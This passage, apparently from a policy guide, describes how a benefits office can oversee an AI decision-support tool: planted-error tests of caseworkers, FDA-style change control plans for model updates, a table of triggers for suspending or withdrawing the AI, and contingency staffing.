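Removing the caseworkers would also make things worse for the benefits office's claimants, unless the office stopped using the AI too. The updated AI would get 15% of decisions wrong on its own, compared with 13% when caseworkers review its output. Their review helps, but far too little to make the system acceptable, which is what Green means by a false sense of security.

Institutional oversight also depends on people, and in Dane County it lapsed because of staff shortages. A small office may also find it unworkable to hold a public vote on every tool. Amsterdam's rejection of Smart Check after a live pilot better supports Green's approach. His demand for evidence that oversight works seems right whatever one thinks of the public vote, and a planted-error test is one of the easiest ways to get that evidence.

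### Planning for model updates

Under the rent office's promotion record, the system returns to stage 1 whenever the model changes. This is safe, but with a new model every month the system might never leave stage 1. Medical device makers have a similar problem, because a significant change to an approved device normally requires a new submission to the FDA.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a way around it. The maker can submit a plan for future changes together with the device, and FDA reviews both. The plan has three parts:

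- a description of each intended change, specific enough to test
- a protocol for making and testing the changes, including the data, the pass marks and how the maker will inform users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

The maker can release an update without a new submission if the plan covers it and it passes the tests. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, an update that fails its acceptance criteria needs a new submission, although the guidance isn't binding. The plan can't change the device's intended use.

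In a webinar, the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that works with a drug to highlight possible cancers. Under its plan, the maker can speed up the software as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go ahead, but a version for use with a different dose of the drug can't, because the plan doesn't include that change.

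The benefits office could write a similar plan into its contract. The contract might let the supplier correct spelling or support a new file format after a short test. A new model would first have to pass a test on 1,000 stored claims, and the supplier would have to keep the old version running until it did. Any update that turned a summary into a recommendation would need a new promotion review.

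The office should compare each version with both the previous one and the one it originally approved. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, accuracy could fall five points over five updates without any of them failing a test. FDA's requirement to assess all the changes together guards against this.

FDA's plans have two limits for an office like this. They focus on how the device performs, so an update could pass every test and still lead people to check the device's output less. They also depend on the maker knowing what will change. A supplier that rents a general-purpose model from another company may not know when that company alters it. In that case, the office needs its weekly random checks even more.

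### When to restrict or withdraw the role

Before the system goes into use, the office should write down how it will respond to problems, because once something goes wrong, many people will have reasons to wait. The figures here are for the benefits office.

| What the office finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The supplier wants to change the model, prompt or score threshold | Tests the new version on 1,000 stored claims before staff see its output |
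| The override rate or time per case changes by a quarter within a month | Checks 100 random claims within two weeks |
| Staff follow 51 or more of 60 planted errors | Requires a first judgment in every claim and repeats the test |
| The AI misses the pass mark for a named group | Has caseworkers decide that group's claims without the AI |
| The AI is wrong in 12 or more of 100 random claims | Suspends its role at once, then investigates |
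| Over six months, staff make clearly more mistakes with the AI than without it | Withdraws the role |
| Nobody has done the random checks for two months | Suspends the role until someone does |

If the AI's true error rate were still 6%, a fortnightly check of 100 claims would turn up 12 or more errors by chance about once in two years. If the rate had risen to 15%, the first check would turn up that many about 84% of the time. Suspending the AI unnecessarily for two weeks would cause about 8 extra wrong decisions, because the office would lose the AI's small benefit. Leaving the bad version in place for that long would cause about 39. The head of the benefits programme should therefore be able to suspend the AI without first proving what went wrong or asking the supplier.

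The software can stay in use after its role in decisions is withdrawn. The system could go back to writing letters after a caseworker has decided, provided she no longer sees its recommendation beforehand.

The office can suspend the AI only if it can still do the work without it. Suppose the AI cut the time per claim from 40 minutes to 30, and the office reduced its staff by a quarter. Without the AI, the remaining caseworkers could handle only three quarters of the new claims, and the backlog would grow by almost 100 a week. The office therefore needs a plan for overtime or borrowed staff, a rule that claimants with no other income come first, and a way to access the files without the supplier's software. It can practise by switching the AI off for a day every few months.

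Deciding a tenth of claims without the AI gives staff regular practice, but that may not be enough to preserve their skill. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their unaided detection still fell. The office should measure its staff's unaided error rate at least once a year and compare the AI's error rate with both the latest figure and the original 8%. If the unaided rate is rising, the office should retrain its staff while the AI still works well enough to free up time for it.
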